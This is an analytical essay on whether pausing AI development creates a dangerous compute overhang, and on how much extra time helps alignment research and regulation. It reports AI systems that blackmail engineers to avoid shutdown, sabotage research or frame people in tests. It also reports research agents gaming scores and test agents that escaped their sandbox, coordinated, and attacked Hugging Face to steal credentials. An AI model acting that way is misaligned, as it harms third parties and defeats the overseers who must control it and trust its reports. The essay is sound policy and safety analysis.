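If spare chips could make takeoff several times faster, developers might do better not to let them accumulate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in February 2023 that AGI would be safest if it came soon and takeoff was then slow. This was partly because an early arrival would leave a smaller compute overhang, and he also thought developers would find it easier to coordinate early on. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, his statement of OpenAI's strategy, says a slow takeoff would give people time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and write regulations. It adds that leading developers will probably need to slow down together at critical moments.

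Later that year, opponents of a pause used similar reasoning to argue that pausing would backfire. Most proposals at the time restricted model training but not chip research. Computing per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a 20-year one. Meanwhile, safety researchers would have nothing stronger than models like GPT-4 to test their ideas on. The opponents also expected governments to end a pause hastily, even if they had agreed on a schedule at the start.

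Faster progress now is safer only if four things are true. Delay must increase the stock of unused chips and methods, and developers must be able to use that stock quickly once the delay ends. The resulting jump must do more harm than the delay did good. Faster progress must also not build up a large unused stock of its own.

### What a delay adds to the stock

The post *against argument from overhang risk* argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly every input to AI progress, from chips to skilled teams. But it concedes that a sharp jump would be less surprising if a pause held back one input while the rest continued at full speed.

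A cap on the largest training runs is fairly close to that exception, since the central guess was that there would be 11 times as much compute at the end of a three-year cap. The post also cites the 2023 chip shortage as strong evidence against a jump, because it suggests that a pause would not remove every bottleneck. But a shortage also helps keep chip sales up during a cap, so it doesn't seem to favour either side.

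Supporters of regulation gave a different reply in 2023, saying that their opponents were attacking a proposal nobody had made, in which governments pause AI for a few years and then remove every limit. They wanted lasting international rules that would let companies build stronger models after showing that the models were safe. Under such rules, developers would never get to use the whole stock at once. Opponents answered that any stop-gap is temporary, and that if the lasting rules never came, the result would be the kind of pause they feared.

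Evidence about chips probably can't settle that dispute, because the dispute is about what governments will do. Nor can it probably settle another objection from 2023, that an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt might become a tyranny. That would be a serious drawback of pausing, but it doesn't support the claim that hurrying prevents a jump. If anything, a halt enforced that firmly would be less likely to end suddenly.

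### How quickly developers would have to use it

Suppose takeoff would last two years without a pause. If developers needed two years or more to use up the overhang after a pause, safety researchers would lose no time with the strongest models. They would lose a lot only if developers used it up within months, or perhaps a year at most. *against argument from overhang risk* argues that this is unlikely because much of the work has to happen in sequence.

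This reply is convincing for a halt that ends while people still do most AI research, but much weaker once AI can do the research. In the estimates for that case, a one-year takeoff shrinks to roughly three months, or an 18-month one to seven and a half. Those losses are as large as the argument for speed requires, but the estimates depend on guesses about how much extra chips help.

### Whether the jump costs more than the delay gains

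People who cite overhang risk may mean that a pause would do harm overall, or only that it would help less than it first appears. The second claim is much easier to defend. A pause directly delays dangerous systems, and any catch-up afterwards is a side effect of that delay. Side effects sometimes outweigh the direct effect, but *against argument from overhang risk* argues that people should expect them not to until someone has worked through the details.

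In the post's example, capability grows by ten units over ten periods, either steadily or in a jump during the last period. How the two compare depends on where danger begins, which nobody knows. The jump looks worse if danger begins at ten units. If it begins at seven, steady growth gets there at the end of the seventh period, while the jump gets there about seven tenths of the way through the tenth. The jump then delays the danger by almost three periods but leaves very little time to respond once it starts.

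The value of time gained early depends partly on when AGI would otherwise arrive. Someone who thinks AGI is 30 years away has little reason to want a three-year pause today. If the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is about right, the same pause would delay the most dangerous period by most of those three years.

The trade can be written as a simple condition. Let *E* be the months a pause adds before takeoff, *L* the months it removes from takeoff, and *v* the value of a month during takeoff compared with a month before it. The pause is worth having, on this measure alone, if

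*E* > *v* × *L*

In Gan's example, a one-year pause at the Automated Coder adds 12 months and removes about seven, so it breaks even when *v* is 12 ÷ 7, or about 1.7. A three-year halt just before takeoff that left 11 times the compute would add 36 months and remove 10.5, so it would break even at about 3.4. Someone who believes a month of research during takeoff is worth ten months beforehand should reject both pauses.

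That belief is common among people who favour speed, and it has some basis. Researchers can study the most dangerous behaviour only in models capable of it, and governments often act only when they can see a problem. However, the condition treats every month of takeoff as equally valuable. Shortening takeoff from 18 months to 12 might do little harm, while shortening it from six months to none would leave nobody able to respond. The argument for speed is therefore strongest against pauses that would leave a very short takeoff, and much weaker against those that would leave a year or more.

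### More speed can mean more chips

Even if waiting makes a jump more likely, it doesn't follow that hurrying makes one less likely. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, rejects that inference. Even if the first very capable AI needed a large share of the world's computing power, leaving no chips idle, it might still discover algorithms and chip designs that let the same resources run a thousand smarter AIs, each thinking thousands of times as fast as a person.

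Soares and Yudkowsky think there is plenty of room for such a discovery. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about as much as a large light bulb. Using every chip today can't remove an overhang of undiscovered methods. They also doubt that building stronger models sooner will teach people how to make AI care about the right things, which they regard as the problem that needs solving.

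A defender of speed could reasonably answer that an AI with no spare chips would make discoveries slowly, because experiments need chips too. This compute bottleneck may limit an intelligence explosion. But it makes the number of chips in the world matter even more, and Altman's plans to increase that number weakened his argument. In February 2024, a year after Altman warned of a compute overhang, *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reported on his ambition to expand chip production enormously. Soares and Yudkowsky concluded on If Anyone Builds It that the overhang argument had been an excuse.

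The argument could be right whatever Altman's motives were, and some people defended the chip plan on its merits. They said chips are most dangerous when they pile up in ordinary computers and then become useful for AI all at once. If new chips went straight into AI data centres, they argued, developers would see what each increase in computing power did before the next one arrived. They also expected much of the new capacity to be built whether or not Altman raised the money.

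The steady feedback would be an advantage. But new factories make whatever sells, and the added supply lowers chip prices for everyone. If a chip shortage keeps takeoff slow, relieving it would tend to speed takeoff up.

Two thought experiments from the argument over the plan help separate when AGI arrives from how fast takeoff is. In the first, the next hundred years of scientific and industrial progress happen tonight. AGI exists tomorrow, and takeoff lasts about a day. In the second, everyone on Earth sleeps for 20 years and then carries on from where they stopped. AGI arrives 20 years later, but takeoff is no faster. The speed of takeoff depends on the stock of chips and undiscovered methods when it begins, and that stock can be large or small even if AGI arrives early.

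Bringing takeoff forward can reduce the computing power available when it starts, depending on how developers speed up progress. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world will have about 11 times today's computing power in two years and 36 times in three. If developers bring takeoff forward from three years away to two by finding better algorithms, it will start with less than a third as much computing power. If they do it by buying more hardware, and the stock grows sixfold a year as a result, they will lose a year and takeoff will still start with 36 times today's computing power.

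The distinction between spending and software also matters in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. In that model, faster investment produces a faster takeoff, and developers can shrink one overhang only by leaving a bigger one elsewhere.

The most defensible version of Altman's argument would therefore be a case for making full use of existing chips and against rushing to build more. Companies would find that hard, because better models bring in revenue and investment that companies then spend on data centres.

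Fast building can also leave idle capacity. Li (2026), writing for the US Federal Reserve, notes that many major technologies brought overinvestment and a "massive capital overhang", as in the canal and railway booms of the nineteenth century. Li uses the phrase in its economic sense, to mean more capital than anyone can profitably use. But if an AI boom ended the same way, the idle data centres would also be an overhang in the AI sense, meaning unused computing power that could allow a later jump in capability.

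### The search for precedents

People have interrupted the development of other technologies, so history might show whether a jump usually follows. Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for examples in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023). He drew several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of sudden progress and a database of 135 entries, most of which recorded a technology's cost and production over time.

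He looked for a clear upward trend, a pause, and then unusually fast growth back to the old trend. When he found that pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had caused the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work. Apart from a new record in 1947, little happened until 1963, although engines improved enormously. Jet engines began as military equipment and became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Over the next two years the record rose by 164 miles per hour a year, up from 1.8 before, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). It still didn't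 quite return to the trend of the 1920s and 1930s, and then it stalled again.

The graph for optical fibre cables fit even better, but nobody had interrupted their development. Moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth took three simultaneous design changes, where earlier moves had mostly taken one. Particle accelerators also went through slow periods that ended when physicists found new designs. Heninger set these cases aside because he wanted to know what follows a ban, but they suggest that a plateau caused by a missing idea can end in a fast recovery.

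There was no sign of a jump after Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Brewing continued abroad and American industry as a whole improved during the ban, yet Americans drank less after it than before. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices, so the case is weak evidence about the cost of production.

He also pointed to nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters hope that looser rules would cut construction costs by a factor of ten. Nobody expects costs to fall by a factor of about a million, as they would if they returned to the 1960s trend. The example is a useful warning against extending a trend line through decades of restriction, but its evidence is people's expectations rather than what happened after a rule changed.

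Heninger concluded that after an AI pause, progress would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to jump. He suggested several reasons. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or give way to other rules. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, talented people. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its main input, that input will also improve more slowly.

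The negative result is weaker than it seems from several hundred graphs, because most of those technologies never went through an imposed pause that later ended completely, so they couldn't have shown a jump afterwards. Only a handful of cases test the claim, and one of them partly supports it. Bans tend to outlast their original purpose, which is good evidence that a pause is unlikely to end completely but little evidence of what would happen if it did.

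A reader of AI Impacts objected that AI may differ from many other technologies. Those technologies advance only as fast as people research them directly, so a pause builds up little potential for a later jump. AI may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models. Another reader thought such jumps had already happened in deep learning, because researchers had often beaten previous results soon after better hardware let them try new algorithms.

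The land speed record supports this objection. Record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the engines kept improving without them. Frontier training runs make up perhaps a tenth of the demand for AI chips, so AI is more like those cars than like a technology whose suppliers depend on it. But few people cared enough about land speed to spend much money on it. If they had spent more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and progress would have been smoother. AI companies have plenty of money, but a law could prevent them from spending it on training.

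### Warships after the naval treaty

A reader commenting on *are there examples of overhang for other technologies* raised warships, which Heninger hadn't considered. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships until it lapsed in 1936, while aircraft kept improving. By the reader's count, the US Navy had seven large aircraft carriers and one small one at the start of World War II, and it built 27 more large ones. If each small carrier counts as 30 percent of a large one, the fleet grew from the equivalent of 7.3 large carriers to 61.2 by 1945, more than eightfold.

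Heninger looked into it and found records of total naval tonnage that seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for any other great power. He didn't trust the records because they mixed warships with support vessels and appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. Another commenter added that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war with Japan, and that without the war it wouldn't have built such a fleet, with or without a treaty.

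That objection is persuasive about the number of ships, but the case still shows how an international limit can end. Britain used a loophole in the treaty, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan left. When the largest industrial power had an urgent reason to build, it could combine ships with aircraft that had improved for years. If a conflict between great powers broke an AI agreement, the result might be similar, with governments more interested in catching up than in pacing themselves.

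### OpenAI's short pauses

OpenAI's brief pauses in 2026 involved frontier AI, but they were far too short to test the claim. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year, it grows by only about 5 percent in two weeks, which is an overhang of 0.02 orders of magnitude, compared with about one for the three-year halt. Researchers could also spend a short pause planning, writing code or analysing old experiments, and then catch up on the small backlog in ways that wouldn't be possible after three years.

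Faster work after a pause would not prove that the pause caused it. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August, OpenAI's experiments per researcher reached their highest number since the company began counting in January 2025. AI agents had taken over much of the routine troubleshooting. When the pace is already changing that much, nobody could isolate the effect of a 5 percent increase in chips.

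### How often technologies jump

Related evidence covers sudden progress of any kind, with or without a pause. AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new design reaches 800 today, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so it came 95 years early.

The study covered 38 trends that the researchers picked because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average for technology. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve had a jump of over a century that clearly broke with the past trend, and ten events produced all of these jumps. About 1.4 percent of new data points were jumps of this size. Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of even ten years. One was computer chess ratings from 1984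 to 2018, and the other was the errors of image-recognition systems around the time of AlexNet, the 2012 program that helped start the deep learning boom.

One of the ten events looks a little like an overhang. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how a British newspaper offered a large prize for a transatlantic flight, then suspended it during the First World War. Within months of the war's end, two pilots made the first non-stop crossing in a modified bomber, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. But Grace's explanation has more to do with range. Aircraft had been getting faster for years without affecting the record for crossing speed, because none could fly the 1,600 miles or so across the ocean. The first one that could added all of those speed gains to the record at once.

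AI could have thresholds of this kind. A model that makes too many mistakes to finish a month-long research project might suddenly become useful when its error rate falls a little further. Most broad measures of AI have improved more smoothly. When researchers extrapolate average benchmark scores over a tenfold increase in training compute, their predictions are usually within 20 percentage points of the actual scores. A common factor behind eight standard benchmarks has risen smoothly as compute grew about 100,000-fold.

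Most large surprises have occurred on single tests. GPT-3 improved dramatically on arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 did so on a test chosen because larger models tended to do worse on it. Each improvement came with a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute.

This evidence that capabilities tend to rise smoothly with compute makes an unexpected jump from ordinary growth less likely. It is much less reassuring about a halt, which could let compute rise 11-fold between one frontier model and the next. A company that went straight to the largest run it could afford would lose the chance to notice a dangerous ability while it was still weak.

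## Judge what extra time teaches about deployment and alignment

In 2023, a pause would have given researchers more time with models that couldn't act coherently in the world, let alone deceive people or break into computers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, compares alignment work on those models (getting them to act as their developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks slowing down made little sense then but makes sense now, because current models can go wrong in many of the ways that matter and researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it added even a year or two before models became critically capable and companies spent that time on alignment.

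The AI Futures Project thinks a year or two of extra time is too little. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, even if companies used AI to speed up safety research. American companies lead Chinese ones by only months, so Lifland thinks the United States would probably need an international agreement to get that much time.

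Part of the disagreement is about how far to reduce the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and each extra year halves it. Two years would cut it to 5 percent, a large reduction, but getting below 1 percent would take more than four. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small", yet he still rejects a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this position as a belief in operational excellence plus a moderate amount of caution. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what comes next.

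So both sides agree that people can learn to make current models safer. They disagree about how far those lessons will stretch.

### What a year produces

Companies learn from a model by letting people use it and watching what goes wrong. They look for the cause, change the training or the safeguards, and test again. Each round improves the current model but helps with later models only if the lesson still applies to them.

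A round of testing and correction can be quick. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave early access to GPT-6.2 Astra to SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests in a set about evading biological screening. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. After the correction, the model refused every request in the set. OpenAI released it on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio got access.

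An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had still refused such requests with its filters off, so that good behaviour hadn't carried over to the next model. The test had carried over, which is how SecureBio noticed. (With the normal filters on, the new model refused throughout, so the gap was in the second line of defence.)

Finding out why a model misbehaves takes longer. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models placed in a fictional dilemma would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem in the Claude 4 models mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. That training had been enough when people mostly chatted with the models, but it didn't teach them how to behave when they used software tools on their own. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, six months after Claude Opus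 4, no longer misbehaved in these tests.

Better testing tools also take months to build. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters. The system had to do at least as well as the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty programme, who are paid for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that, by the company's own comparison, it met the goal in October, about three months early.

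At that pace, one team could use a year of delay to find, explain and correct perhaps two serious failures, and many teams could work at once. That fits Amodei's case well. But Lifland wants developers to know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI before anyone builds it, and it's unclear how many rounds of this work on weaker models would give them that confidence.

Deployment also reveals some failures better than others. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised users' mostly negative reactions ten days after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model solved extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what people wanted, a weakness Mowshowitz had thought was in the past. That's one commentator's impression, but a failure this common is hard to miss once many people use a model. Users would see no sign of trouble in a model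 that behaves well only because it isn't yet capable enough to get away with behaving badly.

### Do the corrections carry over?

Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show how much a company's method of correcting a model matters. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Then they trained it on different kinds of examples.

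| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in scenarios much like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

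Showing the model good behaviour in near-copies of the test helped surprisingly little. In the most efficient examples, which looked least like the test, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of the answers also mattered a lot. In one step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

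The advice examples also helped most on a broader assessment of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had trained on scenarios resembling the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. This kind of training can make a slowdown look more productive than it is, because models stop failing the tests while most of the problem remains.

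Another experiment started with a model that chose blackmail 65 percent of the time. Training it on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the rate to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the gains lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning. That is encouraging, but the researchers chose training tasks that reward harmless behaviour. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

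This is good evidence that a lesson can carry over between very different situations. A slower path depends on lessons carrying over from one model to a much stronger one, and there is less evidence for that. Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues had no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

Seven months later, a colleague at the same company sounded less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than an experimental finding, so it doesn't overturn the earlier results. Both can be true if some kinds of training generalize and most don't. Researchers would then have to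 find out which kinds generalize in each new generation of models, since they don't fully understand why the successful kinds work.

What a model learns before alignment training also affects the result. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing how an AI should behave, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. A company therefore can't assume that repeating last year's alignment training on a new model will produce the same result.

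### Seeing what went wrong

The loop also depends on people noticing failures. They now rely heavily on what a model does and on the reasoning it writes down as it works. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less to check. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

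This complicates the idea that extra time is always more valuable later. Stronger models have more of the dangerous abilities that researchers want to study, but it may also be harder to see how the models use them. The models of 2026 are capable enough to fail in ways researchers can learn from, and people can still read much of their reasoning. If that combination is temporary, it's a good reason to spend extra time at roughly this level of capability.

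Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might make up for some of the loss. In 2025 Amodei hoped for the equivalent of an accurate MRI scan of a model, but warned that AI was ahead of the research needed to understand it. Lindsey's team at Anthropic once worked mainly towards a full understanding of models' internal mechanisms. It now puts more effort into research likely to help within 18 months, partly because it has real incidents to investigate. A delay of a year or two would suit this newer work but might be far too short to reach a full understanding.

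### When AI does the alignment research

If AI can do alignment research, a year of delay could bring much more than a year's worth of progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI can do this research on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. They assigned each failure to a team of five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and checked the model's scores on three to five tests. It could repeat this process for up to 48 hours. The researchers hid one more test from the agents to check whether the improvements were real.

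For all ten failures, the agents' leading method improved the model's score on the secret test. Their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent.

The 28 humans in the study averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On the seven failures the humans worked on, the agents beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the scores, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150, so a company could afford to run many agents during a slowdown. In the Anthropic experiment that IFP described,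 nine agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000.

Chen and colleagues also tried using one model to help align a slightly stronger one, which is closer to what companies will need. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

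These results make it likely that AI can quickly correct failures that people already know how to measure, so calendar time may soon stop being the main constraint on fixing them. But someone first has to discover a failure and build a test for it. Some of the most serious failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

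The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that did might be harder to catch.

Without a clear test, researchers have to judge which ideas are promising, and AI seems much worse at that. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of AI safety proposals and discuss their disagreements before settling on scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs they felt strongly confident about. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with their preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better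 than chance.

The estimated figure for humans was 77 percent, which is clearly better, but it still means experts disagree on almost a quarter of the pairs, even after discussion and even where they feel sure. If people can't reliably tell good safety research from bad, more time and AI labour will produce a lot of work that nobody knows how to use.

Some of the necessary research may also have to happen in sequence. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the question of whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research that a larger workforce can't speed up. If it needs 20, a two-year delay would cover a tenth of the work at human speed. To cover all of it, AI would have to make the sequence itself ten times as fast. That could happen if the work is mostly thinking, because AI can think faster than people. It would be much harder if every step depended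 on watching how a new generation of models behaves.

I don't know of any evidence that settles how much of the problem is like this.

 

People who think current alignment work is going well can still worry about future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about later ones. He would even find it a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical human.

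### Early access for defenders

Extra time can also help people prepare the rest of the world, and those preparations may outlast corrections to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to release to everyone. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

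Those organisations therefore had a head start of about two months. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. If competitors stayed on trend, defenders might have had several more months before attackers could get an equally capable model without such safeguards.

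A repaired software flaw stays repaired whichever model comes next, so staged release depends less than alignment training on lessons carrying over to later models. A stronger model may still find flaws that the last one missed. Such work has continued, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a service that checks open-source software for flaws at its maintainers' request, as well as a post on the spread of advanced hacking abilities to another model, GLM-5.3.

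How much the head start achieved remains unproven. Epoch AI found that the practical gain in discovering flaws was unclear, and defenders can repair only the flaws that someone has discovered. Organisations outside the programme also had less time to prepare. Measuring the benefit would require comparing the number of serious flaws participants repaired before June with the number they would have repaired anyway.

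Staged release also has drawbacks for learning. A small group of defenders will notice fewer of a model's odd behaviors than millions of users would. And unless the company also slows its research, it can use the model to build the next one while everyone else is still studying the current one.

### Time with weak models and time with strong ones

A year of delay can mean another year with the models people already have or more time with each stronger model that follows. The mix depends on what causes the delay and what form it takes.

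| Kind of delay | What people can study in the added time |
|---|---|
| Chips or money run short | Each generation of models for somewhat longer |
| An idea is missing | Current kinds of model, which may differ from the kind that becomes AGI |
| A cap on training runs that starts now | Models like those of late 2026 |
| A halt at the Automated Coder | AI that can do a company's coding, including code for safety research |
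| A waiting period after each new model | Every new model for a few weeks or months, including the strongest |
| Staged public release | One strong model, mainly for the organisations with access |

If a shortage causes the delay, the extra time is spread fairly evenly. A missing idea could be the least useful cause of delay for alignment, because researchers might be studying the wrong kind of system. If Byrnes is right that AGI will come from a new algorithm, decades of experience with language models might teach them little about how to align it.

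A cap provides plenty of time with models that are already informative, but the next model could be much stronger. The central estimate for a three-year halt was an 11-fold increase in computing power, or 43- to 300-fold once better methods are included. Chen and colleagues tested models that differed 4.7-fold in size, which corresponds to about 22 times the compute by the rule of thumb that training compute grows with the square of a model's size. Their result therefore covers a gap like the 11-fold one from chips alone, but not the 43- to 300-fold one. It also comes from models that are tiny by frontier standards, none of which could do AI research. Companies could make the gap easier to cross by training several intermediate models after a cap ends.

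The rules of a halt also affect what people learn. If companies can keep serving customers, people can still watch for failures, but they can test corrections only if the rules also let companies update their models.

A waiting period adds time when models are most capable. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland simulated this rule, assuming that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. In the simulations, it delays the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait, which would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it throughout takeoff.

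The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows roughly what fits into such a period. Fourteen days would have been enough for OpenAI's correction, which arrived on day 11, but not for SecureBio's final report on day 18. Sixty to ninety days would allow about three or four rounds of that length, but not a six-month investigation like the one into blackmail, so a company that found that kind of problem would have to wait longer.

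Some delays add almost no time. Lifland estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

The evidence also bears on *v*, the value of a month during takeoff compared with a month before it. A value of ten would have been easy to defend for a pause in 2023, when researchers could learn little from such weak models, but it's harder to defend for a halt close to the Automated Coder. The models available then could already show many dangerous behaviours and do much of the research on correcting them, and companies could assign far more of their AI agents to safety than they would in the middle of a race. A three-year halt just before takeoff breaks even when *v* is about 3.4. The true value is probably lower than that if most alignment problems resemble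 the ones Chen and colleagues studied. If the decisive problems appear only in much stronger models, *v* is higher, and waiting periods during takeoff would help more than a longer halt before it.

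## Judge whether warning shots lead to action

Developers can correct many failures on their own, but governments and the public often act on a danger only after it has done some harm. In an interview recorded on 2 July 2026, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, explained why this would make a sudden speed-up dangerous. People first encountered weaker versions of cars, guns and other technologies, and learned from harms they could manage. If AI made five years of progress in one, Ord argued, it could skip the intermediate failures that would otherwise lead people to regulate it or make it safer.

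The comparison with cars is optimistic because cars improved slowly. Americans had been buying mass-produced cars for about 60 years before federal rules required seat belts in new ones, while AI companies release stronger models every few months. A warning shot helps with the next model only if a weaker one causes an incident, someone detects and discloses it, people work out what went wrong, and they change what they do before the next model arrives.

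If each of those four steps had an 80 percent chance of happening, all four would happen about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). A gradual path improves the odds by giving people several tries. With three independent incidents, the chance that at least one leads to timely action is about 79 percent. But incidents at AI companies aren't independent. A company that misses one because nobody is monitoring its test systems will probably miss the next for the same reason.

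Five days after Ord's interview, OpenAI resumed a set of cybersecurity tests. The events that followed are the best evidence so far on all four steps.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The tests measured how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them on virtual computers meant to keep the agents apart from each other and from the internet, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. They got hold of passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code.

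Most of the agents involved were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents kept looking for another way to get a passing score, which led them to Hugging Face.

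The warning came while the harm was still small. Amodei wrote in September that no one had been hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He thought an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had recently released, but the research model stood out for its persistence. A company could therefore increase its models' computing power very gradually and still see a sharp change in how they behave, which is a problem for anyone relying on small steps.

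### Eight weeks of missed signs

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to, but the people who later handled the security response didn't know how significant this was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity tests and identified the improvised message board, but OpenAI acknowledges that the on-call team advised against stopping the run. Two weeks later, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

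Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face, the victim, detected and contained the intrusion itself and told law enforcement days before OpenAI linked the attack to activity on its own network. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. OpenAI spotted the suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the attack on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

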